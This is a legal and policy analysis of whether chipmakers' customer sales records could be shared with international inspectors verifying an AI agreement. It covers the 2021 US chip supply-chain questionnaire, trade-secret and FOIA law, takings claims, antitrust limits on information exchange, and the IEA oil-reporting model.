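In 2021 a chip shortage was stopping car factories, and the US government could not find out where the chips were going. Suppliers suspected some buyers of stockpiling, and buyers complained that suppliers would not give them clear answers. Leonard (2021) reported in *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data* that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had heard allegations that some companies were buying two or three times what they needed. Her department had been trying to get clearer information for months, but many companies had refused to hand over business data.

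On 24 September 2021, the US Bureau of Industry and Security published a questionnaire, *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*. It had 26 questions, half for companies that make or sell chips and half for companies that buy them. Foreign companies could also answer, and the deadline was 8 November.

BIS asked producers about their sales of each type of chip since 2019, days of inventory, delivery times and how they allocated supply when they could not fill every order. For the products with the longest backlogs, it also asked for the past month's sales and the top three customers, with each customer's share. It asked buyers what they had bought, how much stock they held and how much they ordered through distributors. Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version.

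The request was voluntary, but Raimondo was talking about compulsion the day before it appeared. She warned the industry that she might use the Defense Production Act, which also authorizes BIS's compulsory surveys, and then told Leonard, "If they don't comply, then they'll leave me no choice."

The strongest objections came from Taiwan. In early October, TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, said the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said its chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. Alex Fai, an opposition leader in parliament, asked whether TSMC would still be competitive if it supplied everything. An investor petitioned a court to stop the company from naming its customers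 to foreign governments. Three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, so the department could have asked them directly or sought their consent.

South Korea's trade ministry also expressed concern. *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) quoted an analyst, Kim Young-woo, who saw "geopolitical risks" in giving the United States information about Chinese customers. The Japan Times reported that people in China worried Washington would use the information to sanction Chinese companies. South Korea and Taiwan also have laws protecting sensitive technology, which are a separate obstacle from the contracts.

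On the day of the deadline, Raimondo said the chief executive of every major chip producer had assured her they would comply, according to Bloomberg. Their submissions were less complete than that suggests. TSMC left out customer-specific information. Samsung, after consulting the department, disclosed no customer information "due to contractual obligations". SK Hynix, the other big South Korean memory maker, spoke of maintaining its clients' trust.

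Before the deadline, the department seems to have agreed to let companies group their sales under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile" instead of listing clients, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021). Israel's Tower Semiconductor described its customers' industries but did not name the customers. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips, left most of the public form blank and attached a confidential data sheet, so the department may have received more information from some companies than the public could see.

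Samsung's reason is plausible, because confidentiality clauses usually allow disclosure that the law requires, and Raimondo had only threatened to require it. If she had done so, Samsung could have told its customers that it had no choice, at least where American law could reach the records. BIS later ran a survey that microelectronics companies were legally required to answer, and promised to publish only aggregate figures, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

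### What the department learned without the names

More than 150 organisations, including nearly every major chip producer, responded to the U.S. Department of Commerce's request for information on the semiconductor supply chain, and the department was pleased with the responses. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* reported that median demand for the chips buyers highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019. Buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to under five. The shortages were worst in a few kinds of chip, including older logic chips for cars and medical devices, and the main cause was a lack of factory capacity.

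None of this required customers' names, because the department was asking about the market as a whole. The answers were much less useful for finding hoarders. Low median stocks suggest that most buyers who replied were not hoarding, but a few could have held large stocks without raising the median much, and hoarders had good reason not to reply. To identify a hoarder, the department would have needed to compare what sellers had shipped to a particular company with what that company reported holding.

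An inspector testing a state's declaration has to make the same kind of comparison. If Nvidia answered as the South Korean companies did, it might report that nearly all its AI chips went to "data centres". The inspector could learn how many chips Nvidia had sold in total, but not which country any of them went to.

The department said it was contacting companies that had not replied or had replied less fully than their peers, and that it expected to get the information it needed. Its published results mention no compulsory orders.

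### Why a foundry protects its customers anyway

TSMC would have had reasons to refuse even without a contract. In October 2021 it told Caixin (*Top Chipmaker TSMC Rebuffs U.S. Request for Supply Chain Information*) that it would never do anything that "could impair the interests of our clients and shareholders". Its clients included Qualcomm and MediaTek, which both sell phone processors. If MediaTek learned how many wafers Qualcomm had ordered and for which manufacturing process, it could make a good guess at what Qualcomm was about to launch.

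Customers have to give a foundry confidential details months before a product goes on sale, so they need to trust it. Spansion's contract added protection by requiring TSMC to keep a firewall between Spansion's work and that of Spansion's competitors, and by barring TSMC from making competing memory products in the same facility.

Memory makers such as SK Hynix sell one design to many buyers, so they worry that a buyer who knew their stocks and prices could play one supplier off against another. A source told Lee and Yang that a leak of everything the department wanted would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another".

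Nvidia has both problems, because its chips are standard products, like memory, and its largest customers compete with each other to build AI data centres. None of them would want the others to know how many chips it is about to receive.

These motives are real, but companies may overstate how much disclosure would harm them. In the second quarter of 2021, TSMC had 52.9% of the foundry market and Samsung had 17.3%, so some customers could at least threaten to leave. A company that designs advanced AI chips now has almost no alternative to TSMC. It might move its less advanced chips elsewhere or help a rival foundry catch up, but it could not easily punish TSMC for obeying an order. Disclosure to a government is also much less harmful than disclosure to a competitor, if the government can keep the data secret.

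### If every vendor had to disclose

A government could respond by requiring every vendor to report its customers. If only Nvidia had to report, some customers might switch to AMD to keep their purchases private, but switching wouldn't help them if AMD had to report too. A binding rule would also trigger the usual contract exception for disclosures required by law, so it would address the legal objection as well as part of the commercial one.

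The events of 2021 fit this argument but do not prove it. According to the Commerce Department, SK Hynix indicated in October that it would be very forthcoming, but a month later both it and Samsung withheld sensitive details. Perhaps neither company wanted to be more open than its rival, but their contracts and their fear of upsetting Chinese customers could also explain why they withheld the details.

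The argument works only if the rule covers every seller a customer might turn to. A duty on Nvidia and AMD would not bind Huawei, although few American or European data centres could replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. Customers could more easily avoid the rule by buying from a reseller in a country that had not adopted it. The rule would therefore have to cover server builders, distributors and resellers as well as chip designers, and the buyers with most to hide would look for any seller it missed.

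Requiring every vendor to report would still leave a cloud company harmed if a leak showed a rival how many chips it had ordered. It might even make leaks more damaging, because one office would hold every vendor's orders and a single leak could expose the whole market. It also would not reassure a Chinese customer who expects the US government to use the information against it.

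## Does trade-secret law protect customer lists from inspectors?

The law protects a trade secret only if its owner has tried to keep it secret, and the confidentiality clauses that chipmakers sign are also evidence that they try to protect their customer records. Much of a chipmaker's sales ledger probably qualifies. But trade-secret law mainly restrains competitors, employees and business partners, and it rarely stops an official from collecting records. US law puts tighter limits on what officials do with the records afterwards, and it is unclear whether a BIS official could legally pass them to an international inspector today.

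### When is a customer list a trade secret?

Members of the World Trade Organization, including the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea, have agreed on a three-part test for trade secrets in Article 39 of TRIPS, their agreement on intellectual property. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

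Whether a customer list counts as a trade secret depends largely on how hard it would be for someone else to compile. In *Morlife v. Perry* (1997), a sales manager left a California roofing company for a new competitor and took a collection of customers' business cards. A state appeals court held that the customer list was a trade secret because the company had spent time and money finding building owners who would pay for its kind of service and had restricted access to its records. The court noted that judges are reluctant to protect names that anyone could find in a business directory.

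Nvidia could hardly claim that the names of its largest customers are secret, because Microsoft, Meta and others discuss their purchases in public. But its full customer records could still be secret. Under TRIPS, a collection of information can be secret "as a body" even if outsiders know some of the items, and few people outside Nvidia could list all its buyers with the price, quantity and delivery date for each.

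Trade secrets can also lose their commercial value over time. A delivery schedule is worth little to a competitor once the chips have arrived, and the price of a chip that nobody buys any more may be worth nothing. Inspectors would want several years of records, so some of the information they asked for might no longer count as a trade secret.

### What could an outsider learn from the ledger?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an entry in Nvidia's ledger shows a cloud company buying 40,000 chips at $30,000 each, half for delivery in March and half in September. If AMD saw the entry, it could offer its own chips for slightly less in time to replace the September delivery. Without it, AMD would have to guess how low to bid. Another buyer paying $33,000 per chip would demand the same price if it saw the entry.

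An investor would care more about the total. Nvidia depends so heavily on a few direct customers that their orders alone would give a good idea of the next quarter's results before Nvidia published them.

A foreign government that obtained a chipmaker's customer list could see where companies were building the largest data centres and which public agencies were buying chips. It might also find some of its own companies among the buyers. It could use this information for sanctions, spying or sabotage.

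Some evidence from the grocery industry suggests that competitors value such data. At the trial that led to the Supreme Court's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), witnesses testified that grocery chains spend time and money estimating their rivals' sales to help them decide where to open new stores. Actual figures would make those estimates much more accurate. The trial judge accepted that disclosure could do some harm but did not find that it would be substantial.

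An inspector checking a state's declaration would need only the buyer, quantity, destination and delivery date from the entry. Leaving out the price and any undelivered orders would remove most of the information AMD or an investor wanted, but a foreign government would still learn where the chips were.

### Exceptions for public authorities

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over the theft or misuse of trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* exempts any "otherwise lawful activity" by a federal, state or local government body from both the Act and the related criminal offences. Nvidia therefore could not sue BIS under the Act for reading invoices that BIS had lawfully demanded. The exception covers only activity that is already lawful, so BIS would still need a subpoena or some other authority to compel disclosure.

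The same section protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official in order to report a suspected crime. An Nvidia employee who told BIS about smuggled chips would be safe from a trade-secret claim, but one who told an international inspector could not rely on this protection, because the section does not mention foreign or international officials.

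The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, leaves in force any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities for the authorities' work. It also treats a disclosure as lawful if EU or national law requires or allows it. A member state could therefore require chip distributors to open their records to international inspectors without breaching the directive. According to the directive's preamble, authorities must still respect their own duties of confidentiality.

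TRIPS is no obstacle to such laws either. It requires states to protect secrets against dishonest commercial practices, such as breach of contract, and obeying a lawful order would not normally count as one. Its separate rule for data that companies must submit to governments applies only when they seek approval to sell medicines or farm chemicals.

Voluntary requests are riskier for the chipmaker than compulsory ones. A chipmaker may reveal its own secrets to anyone, but a large order can also be the customer's secret. If Nvidia promised to keep the order confidential and then showed it to an inspector who had no power to demand it, the customer might sue for misuse of a trade secret as well as for breach of contract.

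### Can an agency pass the records on?

Once a federal agency has the records, its staff are subject to the Trade Secrets Act, an older criminal statute (section 1905 of title 18). Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets or confidential business data can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs, unless the disclosure is "authorized by law". The Act covers official decisions to disclose as well as leaks, so the head of BIS could not make a disclosure legal just by approving it.

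The authorisation can be fairly general. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* (1981), a legal opinion on an earlier export-control law, lists forms that the government or the courts had accepted, including subpoenas, requests from congressional committees acting within their powers, and regulations based on a statute that allows the agency to waive confidentiality. A treaty might also be enough if it takes direct effect in American law.

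The most likely source of authority to release export records is the confidentiality rule in the export-control statute. Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department must withhold from the public any information it obtains through licence applications, reporting rules or investigations, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, also lets the under secretary who runs the bureau approve the release of licensing information.

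An administration that wanted to share the records could argue that a Secretary who may publish them may also show them to one inspector in confidence. The Department of Justice used similar reasoning in 1981 to let the Commerce Department share export records with law-enforcement and intelligence agencies. It concluded that the Secretary could decide for a whole class of records at once, and that the president could direct the Secretary to do so. On this view, BIS could start giving export records to international inspectors without a new law.

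There are good reasons to doubt that a court would agree. The 1981 opinion dealt with sharing inside the US government, where another law often subjected the receiving agency's staff to the same penalties for leaks as Commerce Department staff. The Trade Secrets Act would not apply to an international inspector who leaked, because the inspector is not a federal employee. The current statute also lists who else may see the records: Congress, its audit office and other federal agencies. It protects information "furnished in connection with any international agreement", which suggests that Congress expected some information to go abroad, but it contains no clear instruction to send it.

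Congress has explicitly authorized information sharing in other laws. A law on American investment abroad allows the government to share certain information with allies and partners for national-security purposes (U.S. Code). The law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention orders officials to give confidential company data to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, as the convention requires (U.S. Code). A chipmaker's lawyers would argue that Congress would have written something similar for export records if it had wanted inspectors to see them.

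Even if the administration won that argument, the next Secretary could reverse the decision. The decision would also leave out most domestic sales. BIS could collect data on those sales through an industry survey, but it would need a separate finding before it could share the answers. A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, limits the use of the electronic filings that exporters make before shipment to official purposes authorised by the Secretary. An agreement that depended on American sales records would need a new statute.

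### Could a competitor simply ask for them?

Chipmakers' export records at BIS are fairly safe from rivals' requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. Congress protected these records in 1979, after a court ruled that the existing law did not clearly exempt them. A Senate committee objected to giving competitors the value of a sale, the parties and the shipping date. Dante Fascell, a member of the House, said that customers' names and prices were, and should be, trade secrets. The protection also applies when the requester supports arms control. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department withhold licensing data from the Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons.

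Exemption 4 of the Act, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, would be the main protection for records of domestic sales. The case about grocers' sales concerned this exemption. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked for each store's annual takings from food stamps, and lower courts ordered the government to release them because the harm to the stores would not be substantial. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that companies need not show substantial harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same.

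A chipmaker's sales records would pass that test if the government had promised to keep them secret. The Court did not decide what happens without such a promise, so a law requiring sales reports should include one. Exemption 4 only allows an agency to refuse requests from the public, so it does not determine whether inspectors may see the records. The agency would need authority from another law to share them with inspectors.

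### When would the government owe compensation?

A chipmaker might also argue that the government had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) is the main precedent on takings of trade secrets.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell its pesticides. It sued after Congress passed a law in 1978 that allowed the EPA to use one company's data when judging another company's product, and to disclose much of the data to the public.

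The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property, as Missouri's did. It then asked whether disclosure would take that property away. The answer depended mostly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, and the law had changed twice:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
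|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about such data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that Monsanto marked, and the EPA accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Secrecy only within limits set out in the law | No |

The Trade Secrets Act was in force throughout, but the Court did not regard it as a promise of secrecy to Monsanto. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the earliest data. She thought the Act, under which officials could go to prison for disclosing trade secrets, gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did.

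Monsanto could not stop the government from disclosing its data, even when disclosure was a taking. The Court held that disclosure served a public purpose and that a company's remedy was to sue the government for money afterwards. A chipmaker with a valid claim could make the government pay heavily for disclosure, but could not use the claim to keep its records from inspectors.

The date of an AI agreement would matter in a similar way for chips. Nvidia submitted its existing export records under a law that guaranteed secrecy but let the Secretary release them in the national interest. That guarantee is weaker than the one Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978, because Nvidia knew about the exception. Nvidia would have a stronger claim over documents if officials had made an unconditional promise about them, such as to publish only totals.

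After an agreement, Congress could prevent most claims by passing a law that states in advance who would see the records. A chipmaker that reported a sale under such a law could not reasonably expect to keep it secret from inspectors. Congress could still promise to keep the sale secret from competitors and the public.

This reasoning applies less easily to domestic sales. Monsanto had submitted its later data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas a company needs no special permission to sell chips inside the United States. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a rule that made raisin growers set aside part of their crop for the government. It reasoned that selling raisins, unlike selling dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government may grant in return for property. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*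 (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could then publish.

The government could reply that advanced AI chips are closer to pesticides than to raisins, since an agreement would exist only because states considered AI dangerous. It could also point out that the raisin growers lost their raisins and that publication would have destroyed the tobacco companies' secrets. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court explained that owners lose a trade secret when they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it, so a chipmaker that shows its ledger to an inspector who must keep it confidential still has its secret. Confidential inspection alone would therefore probably not require compensation, even for domestic sales.

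### Who pays for a leak?

A leak to a competitor could destroy the secret, and a chipmaker might struggle to recover its losses from an international body because such bodies often have immunity from lawsuits. Congress dealt with this problem when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the U.S. Code, an American company can sue the United States for compensation if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to a taking of its property. The protected information includes sales and shipments of chemicals. The company must present initial evidence that an inspector disclosed or took its information without permission, and the government must then disprove the claim.

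The company must give a year's notice before it sues, and the government must use that time to seek redress through diplomacy and other means. If the United States has to pay, it must impose sanctions for at least ten years on the person responsible. Under the law, officials and OPCW staff who wrongly disclose the data also face up to five years in prison.

A chip law could copy this arrangement, but the claims might be very large and hard to prove. The buyer, seller, shipping company and BIS would all know about the same order, so a chipmaker that lost a contract to AMD might be unable to show that an inspector was to blame. A right to sue would probably reassure companies less than strict limits on who sees the records, like those in the OPCW's confidentiality rules, or methods that hide customers' names.

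For most commercial customers, the danger is a leak. But the inspection itself would harm a customer that wants to hide its purchases from a participating government. For example, a US intelligence agency that bought chips through a contractor would be harmed if a Chinese inspector read the invoice, even if the inspector never told a competitor.

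## Could sharing sales records break antitrust law?

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, limits what rivals may tell each other, even when both are willing to share. Sellers that know each other's prices and plans find it easier to stop competing, so if Nvidia and AMD willingly swapped order books, their customers would suffer. This is a different harm from a leak of Nvidia's order book to AMD, which would hurt Nvidia.

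These limits are unlikely to stop a chipmaker from giving its own records to a government. They matter more if chipmakers decide together what to report, and most if the collected data gets back to them.

### How shared data weakens competition

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two chipmakers both charge $30,000 per chip. Each is tempted to offer a big cloud company a secret price of $27,000 to win its whole order. But if each chipmaker could see all the other's sales a month later, it would notice a discount and match it, and both would earn less. Neither would then have much reason to offer the discount, so customers would keep paying $30,000 even if the two companies never discussed prices.

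The European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes this effect and several others. Companies can use shared data to signal what they want a rival to do. Sharing can also put companies without access to the data at a disadvantage. The paper's example is a pool of car-insurance claims data in Ireland, which insurers with 98% of the market used to detect fraud.

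How risky an exchange is depends on both the data and the market. The middle column below follows the EU paper, and the right-hand column applies it to AI chips:

| | An exchange is riskier when | AI chip sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | It is recent or about the future | Undelivered orders show what a company is about to sell |
| Detail | It identifies individual companies | An invoice names the seller and the buyer |
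| Number of sellers | There are few | Nvidia designs most AI chips and has few rivals |
| New sellers | They find it hard to enter | A newcomer needs years of design work and scarce capacity at TSMC |
| Products | Rivals sell much the same thing | Nvidia's and AMD's chips differ, and so does their software |
| Demand | It is stable | It is growing fast |

Only the last two rows favour the chipmakers. Frequency also matters, but the EU paper measures it relative to how often companies set prices, so a quarterly exchange might be infrequent for shops that change prices daily but frequent for companies that negotiate a few large contracts a year.

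### The DRAM cartel

Chip companies have colluded before. A handful of companies make nearly all DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers. The US Justice Department began investigating them in 2002, after prices rose sharply the year before.

Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, agreed in 2005 to plead guilty to fixing prices with competitors and to pay $300 million, then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in US history, according to the Department of Justice's *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine* (2005). Infineon had already paid $160 million and Hynix, now SK Hynix, $185 million, Out-Law News reported. Three Samsung executives also agreed to go to jail and pay $250,000 each, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Samsung Executives Agree To Plead Guilty, Serve Jail Time* (2006).

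The conspiracy Samsung admitted ran from April 1999 to June 2002 and directly affected buyers including Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and Apple. The sellers coordinated through emails, phone calls and meetings, according to Fox News' *Samsung pleads guilty in price fixing case*. eWeek described the offence as sharing information to try to set uniform prices.

This was an agreement to fix prices, which is a crime in the United States whatever data the companies share. An honest report to an inspector is not such an agreement. But the case shows that even buyers as large as Dell could not protect themselves when a few chip sellers exchanged information, and buyers of AI chips are in a similar position.

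Sharing information can break EU antitrust law without proof of an agreement on prices. In *Infineon Technologies v Commission* (2020), a case about chips for smart cards, the EU's General Court considered exchanges of information about current prices, production capacity and sales forecasts. The European Union cites the case as an example of a restriction "by object", which means the regulator need not prove that the exchange affected the market.

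### What do the rules allow now?

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally judge information exchanges under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm. In *Maple Flooring v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed wooden flooring makers to circulate average costs and past sales figures. In *United States v. Container Corp.* (1969), it ruled against cardboard box makers because they told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted a particular customer. A ledger of chip sales passed between chipmakers would look a lot like the information the box makers shared.

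For decades companies also had a rule of thumb from 1990s policy statements, which were written for health care but used in many industries. In them, antitrust agencies promised not to challenge an information exchange that met certain conditions. ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces Withdrawal of Information Sharing Safety Zone* lists them: a third party had to run the exchange, the data had to be at least three months old, and every published figure had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25%. The published figures also could not allow anyone to work out an individual company's prices.

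The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023. *Justice Department Withdraws Outdated Enforcement Policy Statements* describes them as "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing". One worry was that software can now extract valuable information from old and aggregated data. The withdrawal did not make sharing such data illegal, since the statements were never binding, but companies lost their assurance that the department would not challenge them for it.

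In December 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The guidelines dated from 2000 and presumed that many collaborations were legal if the participants' combined market share was 20% or less, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology-policy think tank. ITIF wants the presumption restored, but the presumption would not help Nvidia, whose own market share is far above 20%.

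The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* lists "information and data sharing" as a possible topic. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

The European Commission has kept its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which it revised in 2023. They set no age or level of detail at which data becomes safe to share, but they suggest precautions such as a "clean team", a small group of people who may see a rival's data but keep it from colleagues who set prices. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2023) expects companies to rely more on aggregating data and letting it age, because the guidelines leave them unsure how to treat recent data.

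Businesses complain about the uncertainty in both places. In the OECD's set of summaries, *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), the business group BIAC warns that without adequate guidance from regulators, even well-intentioned companies may break the law unnecessarily.

### When each chipmaker reports alone

None of this should prevent a chipmaker from answering a compulsory order on its own. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies only to agreements between separate parties, and a company that fills in a government form has not agreed to anything with its rivals. In the EU, exchanges of information that the law requires also fall outside the ban.

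The EU exception is narrow, however. The European Union notes that competition law still applies when authorities only encourage companies to share information with competitors, or let them choose what to share. A reporting law would therefore protect chipmakers better if it listed the exact facts they had to supply, such as buyer, quantity, destination and delivery date, rather than telling them to "cooperate with inspectors". A European court might also treat a US order differently from an EU or German one.

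Answering a voluntary request is still fairly safe if the authority keeps the answer confidential, but publishing the answer would be riskier. If a chipmaker had described its future capacity, or how it planned to ration chips among customers, in the public version of its answers to the 2021 questionnaire, it would have informed its competitors as well as the government. European officials are already investigating whether companies reveal their commercial strategy to rivals through press releases and calls with investors.

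Data shared with international inspectors could reach a competitor indirectly. Under EU law, a company can be liable for what a third party passes on if the company intended or agreed to the disclosure, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. The company is not liable if the third party acts without telling it and it could not reasonably have foreseen the disclosure. A chipmaker would have a strong defence if it gave records to a treaty body with strict secrecy rules, but a weaker one if it volunteered them to an industry-run verification body staffed by its competitors' employees.

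The rival that receives the data also faces legal risk. EU law presumes that a company uses any sensitive information it gets from a competitor, unless it publicly distances itself from the exchange or reports it. A single contact can be enough to trigger this presumption. If an inspector forwarded Nvidia's sales records to AMD by mistake, AMD would be wise to tell the authorities at once.

### When chipmakers agree on what to report

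Chipmakers might have good reason to discuss a shared technical standard before reporting. Records would be easier for inspectors to compare if every company used the same format, recorded serial numbers in the same way and counted a server with eight chips as eight chips. Drafting the standard together carries little antitrust risk, provided that the companies do not discuss customers or prices while doing so.

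Agreements about which customers to serve carry more antitrust risk. For example, Nvidia and AMD might agree to sell only to buyers who consent to disclosure. This would stop a buyer from resisting disclosure by threatening to switch to the other company, but it would also be an agreement not to compete on privacy, which some customers want. A customer that both companies turned away could also sue them for organising a boycott.

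Good intentions would be a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether that was true, because the Sherman Act does not let companies decide that competition itself is harmful.

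Sharing the names of suspected smugglers is a harder case. When Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in 2025, the decision covered only Nvidia's own sales. A joint list would catch more smugglers, but a wrongly accused reseller could lose every supplier at once. The European Union is open to a similar exchange among online marketplaces, which may share information about sellers of counterfeits to help each other detect illegal sales. Chipmakers could argue that sharing names would help them do the same, but they would be safer if each one reported its suspicions to BIS and BIS published the list.

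A government can remove most of the antitrust risk by writing the rules for sharing sales records itself. Chipmakers can lobby together for such rules, because US antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

### When pooled data returns to the industry

The worst outcome for competition would be a shared database that let every chipmaker look up its rivals' customers. No one has proposed this, but chipmakers could get rivals' data in less obvious ways. For example, an inspectorate might publish statistics, or a national authority might pass records to a chipmaker that its government favours.

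The chip industry already publishes sales figures without exposing individual companies. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an organisation of chip companies, collects its members' sales each month and returns totals for broad types of chip, such as logic and memory, in each region of the world. Members learn how the market is doing but not who sold what to whom. The European Union similarly recommends that, where the law requires an industry to publish data, an association or outside firm collect each company's figures and release only totals.

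Publishing only total sales does little to hide a dominant seller's figures from its competitors. Suppose three chipmakers sell 800,000, 150,000 and 50,000 AI chips to buyers in one country, and an inspectorate publishes the total of one million. The chipmaker that sold 150,000 can subtract its own sales and learn that the other two sold a combined 850,000. If it knows that the smallest company sold at most 100,000, it can work out that the leader sold between 750,000 and 850,000.

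This total would have failed two of the withdrawn US conditions, because it combines data from fewer than five companies and one of them supplied more than 25% of the total. Nvidia's share of sales is so large that no total for AI chips alone could have met the 25% limit. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics partly avoids the problem by combining AI chips with many other products, but its figures are too broad for an inspector to check a declaration against them.

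An inspectorate would therefore need to collect detailed data and publish almost none of it. If it had to accuse a state publicly, it could wait until the sales were old, or report only the number of chips it could not account for. An outside auditor could also check the records so that fewer people saw them. Chipmakers would most need a guarantee that records sent to one member state would not reach a rival's sales managers there.

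### How oil companies report under a treaty

Governments faced a similar problem with oil in the 1970s. After the 1973 embargo, the United States and other oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to share supplies in an emergency. They needed to know where the oil was, and competing oil companies held much of that data. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the companies helped IEA members build information systems on crude-oil costs, import prices and the finances of international oil companies.

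The IEA also wanted the companies to help design, test and carry out its emergency measures. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), governments recognised from the outset that this could expose the companies to antitrust and breach-of-contract claims in the United States. Congress responded in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, which set separate rules for companies that work together and for data that the government sends abroad.

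Section 252 of the Act (*42 USC 6272*) is the only route to antitrust protection for companies that make voluntary agreements to carry out the IEA's emergency provisions. The Energy Secretary sets the procedures for these agreements but needs the Attorney General's approval, and both must first consult the FTC and the Secretary of State. According to the FTC, it and the Justice Department also help develop and monitor the agreements.

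A company that follows the procedures can still be sued, but it has a defence if it proves that it complied with the rules and that an approved plan covered what it did. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted to injure competition.

Under Section 254 (*42 USC 6274*), the Energy Secretary gives company data to the Secretary of State, who may send it to the IEA. The government must first combine or disguise trade secrets and confidential commercial data so that, as far as feasible, nobody can identify the company that supplied them. It may skip this step for data on sharing out oil during a supply emergency. It may also do so for most other data if the President certifies that the IEA's security measures stop it from revealing the companies to anyone, including other countries. The second exception is suspended if the President finds that other IEA members are not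 sending their own data.

A company that fears damage can petition the President to change the procedures. The President can also stop any transfer of data that would harm competition, violate antitrust law or conflict with national security. If another law keeps the data confidential, the agency that collected the data must agree before the transfer abroad.

A chip law could copy much of the oil law. It would settle whether American officials may send company data to an international body, which is uncertain for export records today. The oil law also conceals which company supplied the data, though not necessarily that company's customers. Under a similar chip law, inspectors could learn that a cloud company had bought 50,000 AI chips without learning how many came from Nvidia and how many from AMD. The total is what inspectors need, though Nvidia's size would make its share fairly easy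 to guess.

The President's veto would suit an AI agreement poorly. The IEA's members were allies that wanted to share oil, whereas an AI agreement would have to work between states that suspect each other of cheating. If the United States could withhold Nvidia's records by declaring that sharing them would prejudice competition, China would presumably want the same right for Huawei's.

### Could the Defense Production Act do the same job?

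The United States already has a broader version of the oil defence. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies in any industry make voluntary agreements at the government's request and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Unlike much of the Act, section 708 is permanent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

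The government has to justify each use. A 1975 White House paper in the Ford Library describes a bill that required officials to find a "direct threat to the national defense". The present text is a little looser, covering conditions that may pose such a threat. An administration that regarded uncontrolled AI as a danger to the country could probably make this finding. It would have a weaker case if its only purpose were to check whether the United States had kept its promises to China.

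Both laws also include a defence for breach of contract, which could matter to a chipmaker whose confidentiality clauses make no exception for government requests. The defence covers only a breach caused mainly by action taken during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement (for the oil law, an international energy supply emergency). A chipmaker that voluntarily sent inspectors a customer's orders every quarter, outside an emergency, could hardly rely on it.

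Neither defence binds a foreign court. Samsung could fully comply with an approved American plan and still have to justify doing so to the European Commission.

For routine reporting, a compulsory order is simpler than either law because it needs no agreement between competitors and usually triggers the exception in confidentiality clauses. A defence like section 252 would be more useful if inspectors needed several chipmakers to work together, for instance to trace a large batch of missing chips.

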